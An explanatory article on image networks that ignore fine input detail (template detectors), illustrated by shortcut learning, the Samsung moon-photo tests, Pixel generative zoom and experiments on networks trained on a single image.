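# When an image network ignores its input: template detectors and how to test for them

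## What a template detector is and how training produces one

A template detector is an image network whose output depends only on how closely its input resembles a template, a pattern stored in the network's weights. Some return a label or a score, while others return a picture, which can be the template itself. The network responds to the coarse shape of the input (its rough outline, category or layout) and fills in the rest from its weights, so the input's fine detail never reaches the output. The output can look excellent, and it can score well on a benchmark if the benchmark's images contain the same pattern. The fault appears when an input has a familiar outline but unfamiliar detail.

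### Basic terms

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels has three numbers per pixel, each between 0 and 255 (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026, Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*). An image network is a function that takes such a grid and returns an output such as a label, a sentence or another image. Its smallest working part is a neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable number called a weight. The neuron adds up the products, adds another adjustable number called the bias, and passes on the result, often after a simple extra step such as replacing negative values with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layer before.

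In a fully connected layer, every neuron has a separate weight for every input. A convolution instead applies one small set of weights at every position in the image, so the same local rule produces each output pixel.

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs, called targets. A common loss is squared error, the average of the squared differences between outputs and targets. To check the result, researchers train on one part of their data and test on the other. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The test digits come from different writers than the training digits, according to the online textbook chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, from Neural Networks and Deep Learning.

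### How a neuron measures resemblance

A neuron with inputs x, weights w and bias b computes w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each input times its weight. For example, suppose a neuron's input is a 3 by 3 pixel image in which 1 is white and 0 is black. The neuron has a weight of +1 for each pixel in the middle column, −1 for each of the other six, and a bias of −1. Its weights form the pattern of a white vertical bar on black.

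| Input image (rows from top to bottom) | w·x | w·x + b |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar: 010, 010, 010 | 3 | 2 |
| Bar without its top pixel: 000, 010, 010 | 2 | 1 |
| Bar without its bottom pixel: 010, 010, 000 | 2 | 1 |
| Bar with a stray white pixel: 110, 010, 010 | 2 | 1 |
| Horizontal bar: 000, 111, 000 | −1 | −2 |
| All white: 111, 111, 111 | −3 | −4 |

The vertical bar gets the highest score of any black-and-white input, and the score falls as the image differs more from the bar. The textbook uses the same idea as a heuristic for describing the neurons inside a digit classifier, where a neuron can detect part of a digit by putting heavy weights on the pixels that part covers.

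Three different damaged bars in the table get the same score. More generally, a change d to the image leaves the neuron's output the same if w·d = 0. A nine-pixel image can change in nine independent ways, and eight of them can satisfy this condition. A single neuron is therefore always a template detector, but a network need not be, since nine neurons with suitably different weights could together preserve every pixel.

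*Mad Max* (2018), a mathematical analysis of deep networks, shows that in a large family of them, each class score is still the match between the input and a template, plus a bias, but the template depends on the input. The network in effect selects a different template for each region of the space of possible images. In this loose sense, nearly every image classifier matches templates. A network is a template detector in the strict sense only if the fine detail of the input doesn't affect its answer.

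### Three grades of ignoring the input

In the extreme case, the network is a constant map, a function that returns the same output for every input. Researchers have produced such networks by training on a single image. Ordinary networks can also behave almost as constant maps, either early in training or on inputs unlike their training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) calls the best input-free answer the optimal constant solution, which under squared error is the average of all the targets. It reports that predictions often converge towards this solution as inputs move further from the training data. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024), Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues found that networks, including convolutional ones trained on MNIST digits, gave nearly the same output for all inputs early in training,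 close to the average target, before they began to distinguish between inputs.

In a milder case, the network's output depends only on the input's coarse shape, so two inputs with the same outline get the same output, however different their details. This is harder to notice because the output still changes when the user swaps a face for a house.

In the mildest case, the network uses the detail, but its output leans towards a prior, meaning what is likely from the training data alone. For example, a faint scar on a face comes out fainter because most faces in the training data have none. This effect can be measured by the transmitted fraction, which is the share of a small change made to the input that appears in the output. It is 1 for an identity map, which returns its input unchanged, and 0 for a constant map. For a network that uses only coarse shape, it is 0 for any change in fine detail.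 For a network that leans towards a prior, it is between 0 and 1.

### Why training permits a network to read only coarse shape

Consider one pixel of the output; the argument is the same for all of them. Let s be the coarse shape of the input, and write the target as

t = g(s) + h

Here g(s) is the part that coarse shape determines. The detail part, h, averages zero over all training examples with that coarse shape. A network that reads only s must return a single number, a, for all of those examples. Its average squared error on them is

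E[(t − a)² | s] = (g(s) − a)² + Var(h | s)

where E[… | s] is the average over examples with coarse shape s, and Var is the variance, the average squared size of h. (The cross term disappears because h averages zero.) The choice of a affects only the first term on the right, which vanishes when a = g(s). The best such network thus returns the average target for each coarse shape, the conditional mean. Its remaining error is Var(h | s), and this is all that reading the detail could ever save.

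Suppose half the training targets have one coarse shape and average 0.2 at this pixel, while the other half have a second coarse shape and average 0.8. Detail moves each target up or down by 0.01. A map that always returns 0.5 has a squared error of 0.0901. A network that reads only the coarse shape has an error of 0.0001, which is 99.9 per cent lower. Reading the detail perfectly would remove only the last 0.1 per cent. If a new image has a mark that should move the pixel by 0.2, the coarse-shape network ignores the mark and makes a squared error of 0.04, 400 times its error in training.

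If h does not vary at all in training, even that last tenth disappears. This happens with the moon, which shows the same face to every camera. A network that copies the detail from its input then has exactly the same loss as one that supplies it from its weights, so the training data provide no reason to prefer either.

The same formula explains why a template can look sharp. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) describes the squared-error optimum as an average over all possible explanations of the input, weighted by how likely each is. When the explanations differ, the average is blurry, as it was for the paper's noisy digits. Averaging targets that are all alike adds no blur, so a network can produce a crisp output without using the detail in its input.

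*Locally-Supervised Global Image Restoration* (2025) states that, for images with missing parts, the function that minimises squared error returns the expected full image given the visible pixels. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives this function explicitly for a finite training set. Its output is a weighted average of the training images, with the largest weights on the images most likely to have produced the input. As the noise in the input falls towards zero, the average approaches the training image that fits best. A network that could compute any function and was trained to the optimum would amount to a lookup in the training set.

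Real convolutional networks do better than that, because each output pixel depends on a limited patch of the input. Nguyen and colleagues trained three designs that strictly enforced this limit to remove noise, undo blur and fill in a masked square, mostly on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The outputs closely matched a formula that assembles the answer from patches of training images, typically to within about 6 per cent of the brightness range. The match was weaker on test images with little noise. Such a network can produce a whole image unlike any in its training set, although the formula uses only patches from that set.

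Training allows a network to stop at coarse shape but doesn't guarantee that it will, because copying the detail lowers the loss slightly further whenever the detail varies. However, in the linear networks that Rubruck and colleagues analyse, the time needed to learn a relation between input and target is roughly inversely proportional to the relation's strength. Detail that hardly varies produces a weak relation, so training may well end before the network learns it.

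### Shortcut learning

Relying on coarse shape when the task calls for detail is an example of shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that scores well on the training and test data but is not the rule the designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its current use and grouped older ideas under it, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect.

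Their demonstration uses a small fully connected network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the experimenters broke the link between location and category, it fell to random guessing because it had learned location. At least two other rules would have fitted the training data equally well: shape, which people use, and a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. *Shortcuts*, by three of the same authors in The Gradient, points out that location and shape were both valid solutions, so there was no reason to expect the network to learn shape rather than location.

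The two sets of test pictures illustrate the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests, which matters for every claim about a template detector. An in-distribution test uses fresh examples drawn the same way as the training data. It can reveal that a network has merely memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a shortcut, because whatever made the shortcut work in training is still present. An out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues add that a good out-of-distribution test needs a well-defined right answer; white noise differs from any photograph, but no label for it is correct. In the numerical example above, the error on an in-distribution test would be 0.0001, the same as in training.

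The same thing happens outside toy problems. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

In Geirhos and colleagues' account, which rule a network learns depends on the combination of its architecture, training data, loss and optimisation method. A convolutional design would have blocked the location rule, while the usual loss for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks trained on coloured digits learn the colour rapidly, and that the category of the digit becomes dominant only later. Konstantinov (2025),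 in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, reports that shortcut learning spreads through all the layers. The early layers contribute mostly by encoding the misleading feature, and the late ones by losing the intended one.

The concept has no sharp boundary. The 2026 paper on coloured digits criticises existing studies for lacking a precise definition that separates shortcuts from core features, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging. Whether a network should discard information also depends on its task. A classifier should give the same answer when a cat moves to the left of the frame, and it may ignore individual whiskers if it only has to name the animal. In a network meant to restore a photograph of the cat, ignoring its position or whiskers is a defect.

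### When relying on a prior is legitimate

Often the input doesn't determine the correct output. Many sharp images shrink to the same small one, and a masked region could have contained almost anything. Blau and Michaeli call such tasks non-invertible, meaning that no method can recover the original from the input with zero error. Denoising, deblurring and enlarging are typically of this kind. Any method for these tasks must therefore use some prior, and a good one improves the result.

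A prior can outweigh the evidence in the input. In one of Blau and Michaeli's experiments, the possible images were 54,000 different digits and 5,400 identical blanks. A method that returned the single most probable image gave more blanks as the noise rose, because the blank was far more common than any one digit image. Realistic output doesn't show that a method used its input either. Blau and Michaeli note that a method could achieve perfect realism by drawing natural photographs at random, with no relation to the original.

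The illegitimate case is when the input determines the detail but the output overrides it. A short calculation shows how much weight the input should get. Suppose the detail h has variance v in the training data, and the input shows it with added noise of variance n. If the network multiplies the observed detail by a factor k, its average squared error is (1 − k)²v + k²n, which is smallest at k = v/(v + n). This value, the transmitted fraction, is one half when the detail and the noise have equal variance, and it approaches 1 as the noise becomes small.

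But k also goes to 0 as v does. In the earlier example, detail moved the pixel by 0.01, so v = 0.0001. If we add noise with a typical size of 0.05 (n = 0.0025), the best k is 1/26. A planted mark of 0.2 is four times the size of the noise and plainly visible in the input, but it moves the output by less than 0.008. The mark is nearly erased, even though a developer could truthfully call this the optimal use of a prior, given the training data.

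## The phone camera that added craters to a blurred moon

Samsung introduced Space Zoom, a camera feature that magnifies up to 100 times, with its Galaxy S20 Ultra phone in 2020. Later models took crisp pictures of the moon, even though their lenses magnify only about 10 times and software supplies the rest of the zoom. The moon looks much the same in every photo, so a network can store its details in its weights. In March 2023, the Reddit user ibreakphotos tested whether the camera had captured the craters in these pictures.

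### The blurred moon

ibreakphotos downloaded a sharp picture of the moon and shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels, so that each pixel covered at least 20 km of the lunar surface. They then applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. According to MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023), they also clipped the highlights, which means setting all brightness values above some limit to the same value. Any differences between those values are then gone for good.

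They displayed the blurred image full screen on a monitor, turned off the lights, walked to the other end of the room and photographed the screen with a Galaxy S23 Ultra. Notebookcheck's *S23 Ultra moon gate* reports that the zoom was 60x. The phone's photo showed craters and other surface features that weren't in the image on the screen.

Samsung had long attributed its zoom partly to merging several frames, which can recover real detail. A hand-held phone moves slightly between frames, so each frame samples the scene at slightly different points, and software can combine them into an image finer than any single frame. But here the scene was a blurred picture on a monitor. Each frame recorded that picture with a slight shift and some noise, so even a perfect merge would only recover the blurred picture. AppleInsider's *It looks like Samsung is cheating on 'space zoom' moon photos* also pointed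 out that every frame showed the same low-resolution picture.

Attempts to repeat the test had mixed results. For PhoneArena's *Concluded*, a reviewer photographed the same blurred picture at 20x and got an even worse blur. When he moved back into the hallway and zoomed in to about 50x, the craters appeared. Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* reports that its writer and more than half a dozen colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect, and TechRadar's *Samsung's Galaxy S23 Ultra shoots for the moon and fakes the landing* also reports a failure. Laptop Mag suggested that differences in software version, room lighting, monitor or amount of blur might explain the different results, and PhoneArena's two shots suggest that zoom level or distance might too. The failures count for less than the successes, because an effect that appears only under certain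 conditions is easy to miss, but they show that the phone didn't add craters every time.

### Two moons and a grey square

In a follow-up test, ibreakphotos put two blurred moons side by side in one picture. The phone added craters to one and left the other "a blurry mess", according to the update quoted in Slashdot's *Is Samsung Faking the AI-Enhanced 'Space Zoom' Photos on Galaxy Smartphones?*. Both moons were photographed through the same lens at the same exposure, so general sharpening would have improved both. The phone must therefore have a recognition step that selects part of the image for special treatment.

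The test doesn't show what the recognition step looks for. HotHardware's *Are Samsung's Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?* describes the untreated moon as a half moon. If so, the two moons had different outlines. It is also possible that the phone treats only one moon per photo.

Another test placed one plain grey square on the blurred moon and an identical square just outside it. Notebookcheck reports that the phone added lunar texture to the square on the moon and left the other one plain. A uniform square contains no hidden detail to recover, so this is the clearest evidence that the texture came from the phone. Because the outer square stayed plain, we know the phone doesn't add texture to every smooth grey area.

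However, *What makes a photo «real»?* (Buchmann, 2023) points out that the square on the moon remained visible under its new texture. The phone therefore kept this large mark and filled in the fine detail itself, rather than replacing the whole moon with a fixed picture.

### Samsung's description of the process

Samsung (2023) explained its moon photos in a statement on 15 March, largely a translation of a Korean post from the year before. The special treatment depends on Scene Optimizer, a setting that recognises common subjects and adjusts the picture to suit them. It has covered the moon since the Galaxy S21 series of 2021. The process has four main steps:

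1. A neural network looks for the moon and marks the area it occupies with a box. Samsung trained it on moons from full to crescent, as they appear from Earth.
2. The phone adjusts the brightness and keeps the focus on the moon. This also darkens the surrounding sky.
3. When the user presses the button, Scene Optimizer checks again whether to apply the "detail enhancement engine". The phone then takes a burst of pictures and merges them into one with less noise. At 25x zoom or higher, it merges more than ten.
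4. The detail enhancement engine, a second use of deep learning, removes the remaining noise and enhances the details.

Samsung adds that recognition fails if clouds obscure the moon or if the picture shows the far side. The far side is just as round but lacks the near side's pattern of large dark patches. So the network probably needs both a bright disc and that pattern, which survives a good deal of blurring.

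The craters could enter at the fourth step. According to BusinessGhana's *Samsung responds to fake Moon controversy*, a reprint of a report by The Verge, a flow chart published with the statement describes the engine as a convolutional network and includes a comparison with a "Reference with high resolution". The report suggests that this comparison adds the missing detail. The comparison could be part of training, since developers usually train an enhancement network by comparing its output with a sharp target, or it could mean that the phone consults a stored picture of the moon. Training fits the description of the illustration for this step on a Samsung support page updated in April 2024, "AI model data learning process". In that case, training would have put the craters in the weights, and the phone would need no stored picture.

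Samsung ended its statement by promising to reduce confusion between the real moon and pictures of it. With a better recognition step, the phone could pass the monitor test even if its second network still added craters from its weights to photos of the real moon.

### Does the defence hold up?

Samsung told PetaPixel that the feature "does not apply any image overlaying to the photo" (*Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI*, 2023). This may well be true, since all the test results can be explained without the phone pasting a stored picture over the moon, and the surviving grey square is evidence against the crudest form of pasting. But the denial leaves the main question open, because a network can draw craters from its weights without any overlay.

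The news site SamMobile offered a more technical defence, based on a video by the channel Techisode TV. In this account, the network simply reversed the Gaussian blur by doing the opposite calculation. With perfectly exact numbers, a Gaussian blur can indeed be undone. The practical limits are severe, though. A blur of width σ (its standard deviation in pixels) multiplies the contrast of a pattern that repeats every L pixels by

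exp(−2π²σ²/L²)

If L is 6σ, the pattern keeps about 58 per cent of its contrast, and sharpening can restore it. If L is 2σ, it keeps only 0.7 per cent. Ordinary images store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. A pattern that varied by 50 steps either way before the blur would vary by about a third of a step after it, and rounding would destroy most of it. Restoring the contrast would also multiply the camera's noise by about 140.

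The phone could therefore have done some real sharpening of the larger features. But undoing the blur could at best have recovered the small, clipped picture that ibreakphotos had blurred, not the craters lost before that. It would also have sharpened both moons and left the middle of the grey square plain. SamMobile attributes the results with foreign objects to the way the network approximates numbers, but that doesn't explain why the network turns flat grey into lunar texture.

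SamMobile also argues that the phone applies the same technology to every photo taken at high zoom. That may well be true of frame merging and general sharpening, but the additional step that produced the craters skipped a second moon in the same photo. The Verge likewise wrote that, for subjects other than the moon, Samsung's software uses only the data the camera captured and won't add windows to a building. However, PetaPixel reported that another Reddit user had posted a zoomed picture of a distant building whose windows looked like Korean or Chinese characters. The settings used were unknown, so the photo is weak evidence. If it was genuine, it would suggest that the phone sometimes invents detail in other subjects too, which would not help Samsung's case.

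Some defenders accept that the phone adds detail but consider it harmless. 9to5Google's *Samsung reiterates how its moon photos work amid controversy* compares the process to solving a jigsaw puzzle using the picture on the box. TechRadar argues that the added details will be correct because the moon hasn't materially changed in thousands of years. This is reasonable for someone who wants an attractive picture of the moon, but less so for someone who wants to know what it looks like tonight. Gruber (2023) imagines a meteor leaving a huge new crater, or a billionaire building a billboard visible from Earth, and argues that the phone would show neither. This probably goes too far, because the grey square remained visible. A large billboard might also show up, perhaps with craters added, while a small new crater could easily be lost.

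### The test that cleared the phone in 2021

The magazine Input had investigated the same accusation two years earlier, using the Galaxy S21 Ultra. Its reviewer had taken a surprisingly detailed moon photo, and a YouTuber responded with a video that seemed to show the phone adding lunar texture to a moon-like object. Input's reviewer tried to repeat this with a clove of garlic on a black background. Michael Fisher, a friend and fellow reviewer, tried a table-tennis ball on a black blanket and lit it from below with another phone's flash. The phone added no texture in either case.

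The tests with garlic and table-tennis balls could show only that the phone doesn't add craters to every pale, round object. Those objects lack the moon's dark patches, so the recognition step probably never triggered the moon-specific processing. Controls like these miss a template detector, because catching one takes an input with the right coarse shape and the wrong detail, as the blurred moon had.

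Input's reviewer also photographed a picture of the moon on a monitor, and again noticed nothing. This is harder to explain, since that picture should have had the right coarse shape. The zoom, the lighting or the older phone may be the reason. But unless the picture was blurred or altered, the test was also weak, because the photo would show a normal-looking moon whether or not the camera added craters from its weights.

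The same problem undermines the comparison that convinced Input's reviewer. He photographed the moon with a Sony A7R III camera and a 200–600 mm lens, together worth about $4,800. The phone's picture was sharper, and when he laid one image over the other, the surfaces matched almost perfectly. He reasoned that a phone pasting in a stored moon would have trouble matching the angle of the craters so exactly, and concluded that the photos were "most definitely not fake". But an image network receives the blurred moon as input, including its dark patches, and can align the finer detail with them. Comparing the output with the real moon is only an in-distribution test, so it can't expose a template.

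Turning Scene Optimizer off didn't settle the question either, because the setting also controls exposure. With it off, the S21 Ultra produced an overexposed white ball. The craters could have been missing because of the overexposure rather than because the detail engine was off.

### What remains hidden inside the phone

As part of Input's investigation, Max Weinbach of the website Android Police searched the camera app's files and found no stored moon textures. He did find a function for setting a "moon weight" in image-enhancement software from ArcSoft. Weinbach suspected a machine-learning model trained specifically for the moon, while Samsung declined to discuss the third-party software. The function's name reveals little about what a network does, and searching for image files cannot rule out a template, because it would be stored in the network's weights.

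Tests without access to the network's weights can show that the phone adds texture to a blurred picture. But when the phone photographs the real moon, such tests cannot easily show how much of the photo comes from the sensor, because the real craters and the learned ones are in the same places. A researcher with the weights could run the detail engine on its own, give it a smooth disc with recognition forced on, and see what detail it adds. They could also calculate how strongly each output pixel depends on the corresponding part of the input. Without the weights, the best substitute is to add small marks to a picture of the moon and measure how much of each survives.

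It is also hard to tell how far the 2023 findings apply to newer Samsung phones. Samsung's 2024 support page describes much the same process. Android Authority reported that in 2025 a fault in a test version of Samsung's software turned moon photos purple beyond 30x zoom when a setting called Intelligent Optimization was at its maximum. The colour was right in the preview and wrong in the saved photo, according to Notebookcheck, so the phone still processed the moon after capture, but the fault doesn't show where the craters come from.

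### Zoom that generates detail

Google has since begun advertising invented detail as a feature. Its Pixel 10 Pro, released in August 2025, offers up to 100x zoom using a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into images by training on pictures with noise added. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* explains that the software uses the few details available, "like shapes and colors", and "fills in the rest of the missing information". The Pixel 11 Pro of 2026 extends the zoom to 120x. According to Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*, the phone merges frames up to 30x and beyond that uses generative AI to rebuild the image with new pixels. Elsewhere, Google advertises "optical-quality details" at up to 120x, a phrase that could lead buyers to think the details came through the lens.

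Isaac Reynolds, who manages the Pixel camera at Google, told The Verge that generative AI is "just a different algorithm with different artifacts". This is partly true, since every method of enlarging a picture has to fill gaps. But the artefacts of older methods usually look like faults, such as blur or jagged edges, while a diffusion model's can look like real brickwork or fur.

Such a model also needs no special recognition of the moon, because it has learned what many kinds of things look like and can supply plausible detail for any of them. When several versions are plausible, it may produce a different one each time. Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025) describes eight runs of a diffusion enlarger on the same low-resolution face, with the same settings. The runs demonstrated the technique and did not test the Pixel. The eight faces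 differed slightly in their eyes, eyebrows, hairlines and bone structure, so the input can't have determined those features. Identical faces would not have proved that the input determined them, because a network with a single stored pattern would also give the same answer every time.

Google appears to recognise the danger with faces. It told journalists that the phone applies special tuning when it detects a person, to prevent "inaccurate representation", and Android Authority describes this as switching the diffusion process off. Detecting a person therefore reduces invented detail, whereas Samsung's phone added it when it recognised the moon. The results for people were still "hit or miss", according to Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos*.

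Invented detail is especially easy to spot in lettering, because an error that would go unnoticed in a leaf can make a letter unrecognizable. In Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is way too good* (2025), a reviewer found that the phone had warped a Pepsi logo that looked roughly right, though pixelated, in the unprocessed photo. The phone also had trouble with small lettering. AppleInsider reproduced a photo by the writer John Scalzi in which wooden signs had indistinct text.

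The same Android Authority reviewer found that a stain on a distant hotel kept its shape and colour, so the Pixel preserved an irregular mark that it could not have learned in advance. He also thought its picture of the moon matched the pattern he had seen. The stain is much better evidence, because a correct moon pattern could have come from training.

A stronger check is to photograph the same scene with a camera that reaches the same zoom optically. Johnson's *Here's how the Pixel's AI zoom compares to a real 100x lens* compares the Pixel 10 Pro with a Nikon P1100, which has a very long optical zoom, on subjects including the moon. She called the phone's zoom "pretty good — at least it seems to be". Such a comparison can directly reveal invented detail in most subjects, but the moon remains a poor choice for the same reason that Input's Sony test failed.

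Pixel owners have a simpler check, since the phone saves the unprocessed photo alongside the enhanced one and records the use of AI in the file. That would have helped Johannsen, who used the 100x zoom to see whether a shape on a distant mountain was a ruin marked on a map. The photo showed a tree, and he took that as definite. He may well have been right, but he had no binoculars to check with, and he couldn't tell from the enhanced picture alone whether the lens had captured a tree or the network had turned an unclear shape into one.

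## Networks trained on one image that return it for every input

A phone maker can train a network on thousands of nearly identical pictures of the moon. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a single picture. Unlike people testing a phone from outside, they could change the network's design, inspect every layer and compare each output with a known right answer.

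### The copying task

The researchers trained each network to copy its input, using only one image, a 28-by-28-pixel handwritten 7 from MNIST. They then gave each network other digits, blends of two digits, pictures of clothing and artificial patterns.

The identity map and a constant map that returns the 7 for every input both fit this training set perfectly. A network's output for new images therefore reveals its inductive bias, the tendency that comes from its architecture and training procedure. The researchers had expected a dull result, because a network can produce a constant output just by storing the 7 in the biases of its last layer.

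They also checked that every design could copy its input. A convolutional layer, for instance, does so if its filter (a small set of shared weights) has a 1 at the centre and 0 everywhere else.

| Type of network | Depth | Output for a new image |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 layer | Mostly noise, with a trace of the 7 if the input resembles it |
| Fully connected | 9 hidden layers | The 7 |
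| Convolutional | Up to 5 layers | A good copy, with a few faults at the borders |
| Convolutional | About 14 layers | The edges of the input |
| Convolutional | 20 layers | The 7 |

The researchers got similar results when they repeated the training, replaced the 7 with a 3 or a 0, or used a colour photograph of a dog or an aeroplane. The optimiser and starting weights did affect the outcome.

The number of weights doesn't explain the pattern. Five-layer convolutional networks still copied their input well with 1,024 channels (parallel filters) per layer, or about 25 million weights in each middle layer. Among fully connected networks without the step that removes negative values, one with 2.5 million weights across several layers behaved less like a single-layer network than a shallower one with 3.2 million weights did. These fully connected networks can represent essentially the same functions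 at any depth, so the difference must come from how training proceeds.

### Why a single fully connected layer gives noise

For one fully connected layer, Zhang and colleagues proved exactly what training produces. Their Theorem 1 gives the output for a test image x as

f(x) = Π∥(x) + RΠ⊥(x)

Here x is the image written as a list of 784 pixel values, and x̂ is the training image in the same form. Π∥(x) is the part of x that is a multiple of x̂. It equals (x̂·x / ‖x̂‖²) x̂, where ‖x̂‖ is the length of x̂ (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). Π⊥(x) is the rest of x, which is perpendicular to x̂. R is the table of the network's random weights before training.

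The layer computes Wx, where W is its table of weights. The proof uses the fact that each training step adds a multiple of x̂ to every row of W. This changes the response to x̂ but not to any image x perpendicular to it, because the change in Wx is proportional to x̂·x, which is 0. Training ends when Wx̂ = x̂. The network then copies the part of an input that lies along the 7 and scrambles the rest exactly as it did before training.

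Take an input with a correlation of 0.3 to the training image. Correlation here means x̂·x divided by the lengths of both images. If the two have equal length, then

x = 0.3x̂ + 0.954n

where n is an image of the same length perpendicular to x̂ (0.3² + 0.954² = 1). The output is

f(x) = 0.3x̂ + 0.954Rn

If the starting weights have a variance of 1/784, R roughly preserves length, so Rn is noise about as strong as n. The output then has a correlation of about 0.3 with the 7 and only about 0.09 with the input it should have copied. For an input with a correlation of 0.9 to the 7, these values rise to 0.9 and 0.81, so the network appears to copy its input as long as the test images resemble the training image.

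If the starting weights were all zero, the noise would vanish and the output would be 0.3x̂, a dim 7. The network would then be a template detector in the strict sense. Every input would produce the same 7, brighter or dimmer depending on how well the input matched it, and a negative match would invert it.

The theorem also shows why a change in the output doesn't prove that detail gets through. If we add a small mark d, perpendicular to x̂, to the input, the output changes by Rd, a random pattern spread over the whole image. The transmitted fraction, the share of the mark that reappears as the mark, is zero on average and typically within about 0.04 of zero, even though the output visibly changes.

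### Why a convolutional network can learn to copy from one image

The fully connected layer has 614,656 weights, 784 for each output pixel, and the single training image gives only one equation per output pixel. A convolutional layer with a 5 by 5 filter has 25 weights, which all output pixels share, so the same image gives 784 equations for those 25 weights. If the image contains 25 linearly independent patches (none is a weighted sum of the others), the identity map is the only solution.

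Theorem 2 in *Identity Crisis* turns this into an error bound for one layer. The bound rises with the number of weights and falls as the patches become more varied, so adding a blank margin to the training image wouldn't lower it. Experiments on deeper networks agree with this: smaller training images and larger filters both made the constant map more likely. With 57 by 57 filters, which cover the whole image from any position, even five-layer networks strongly tended to return the 7.

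### A probe with graded resemblance

To test how the behaviour changes as inputs become less familiar, Zhang and colleagues built images with a chosen correlation ρ, from 0 to 1, to the training image, a 7. They started with random pixels, added just enough of the 7 to reach the desired ρ, and rescaled the result to the same length as the 7. They then measured each output's correlation with the input, which the identity map would return, and with the 7, which the constant map would return.

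The two references, the input and the 7, have a correlation of ρ with each other. At ρ = 0.9, the output of a network that always returns the 7 still has a correlation of 0.9 with the input, and at ρ = 1 the test can't distinguish copying the input from always returning the 7. The test is informative only at low ρ, where shallow convolutional networks matched the input and very deep ones matched the 7.

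Convolutional networks of intermediate depth neither copied the input nor returned the training image. Their outputs traced the input's edges but lost its filled areas. A low score against the constant map therefore doesn't prove that a network copies its input faithfully. Correlation is also a poor measure of blur, as the researchers found with large filters, and it doesn't account for overall brightness. They repeated the main comparisons with squared error and got consistent results.

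### How a convolutional network draws a 7 from the borders

A convolutional network's ability to return the 7 is surprising because the network applies the same filter everywhere. On a blank image, every position away from the border receives the same numbers and must give the same output. To draw a 7, the network has to treat the top of the image differently from the bottom.

The difference comes from zero padding, a frame of zeros that the network adds around the image so that the filter fits at the edges. A 5 by 5 filter reaches two pixels in each direction, so after one layer only positions within two pixels of the border can differ from the rest. After two layers, only positions within four pixels can. The middle of a 28-pixel image is 14 pixels from the padding, so the padding can affect it only after seven layers.

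In a five-layer network with 5 by 5 filters, the influence of the image's edges doesn't reach the central 8 by 8 pixels, so a blank input must produce one uniform value there. A 7 has part of its stroke in that area, so the network could fit the single training image but could never return the 7 for every input. This limit partly explains why the network succeeds at copying its input. The limit doesn't apply at 14 layers, but networks of that depth still responded to the input, so having the edges' influence reach the middle is necessary for the constant map but not sufficient.

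Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this growth from the borders by giving the 20-layer network images smaller and larger than its training image, which is possible because a convolutional network accepts images of any size. The output changed smoothly with the size of the input, and the parts of the 7 kept their places relative to the corners. Pictures of the intermediate layers showed the pattern growing inwards over the last several layers. When the researchers fed test patterns straight into the last ten layers, those layers began to construct a 7. The network therefore stores the template as a procedure for drawing the digit, with no complete picture of it anywhere in the weights.

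The five-layer network's copying rule worked over a wider range of image sizes, performing well at 112 by 112 pixels but less well at 7 by 7, where the border affects every pixel.

Later work on other tasks supports the role of the border. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that zero padding gives convolutional networks more information about position than other common kinds of padding. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, removed the border by joining opposite edges of the image. Their diffusion models, trained on MNIST, then produced images more like a texture than separate digits.

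### Where the input gets lost

To find out where the deep networks lose information about the input, Zhang and colleagues tested each layer separately. They passed MNIST digits through a network trained only on the 7 and recorded each layer's output. For each layer, they then guessed the label of each test digit by a vote among the labelled training digits, giving more weight to those with more similar outputs. This method makes about as many errors as it would on the raw pixels if the layer copies the image, and does no better than chance if the layer gives the same output for every image.

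In an untrained 20-layer network, the voting method became useless after about the sixth layer, because random filters gradually smooth the image away. In trained networks of moderate depth, the error rate rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so the middle layers must still have held the information in a form the method couldn't read. In the trained 20-layer network, the early layers were only slightly better than they had been before training. The last layers received little usable signal from the input and learned to build the 7 without it.

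The researchers found that vanishing gradients, a problem in which training signals fade before they reach the early layers, were at most part of the cause. The early layers of the 20-layer network did change during training, and fully connected networks began to favour the 7 at only three hidden layers, too few for gradients to vanish. The researchers also tried skip connections, which give the input a direct route by adding the input of a block of layers to its output. With these, fully connected networks leaned strongly towards copying, although their outputs became noisier with depth.

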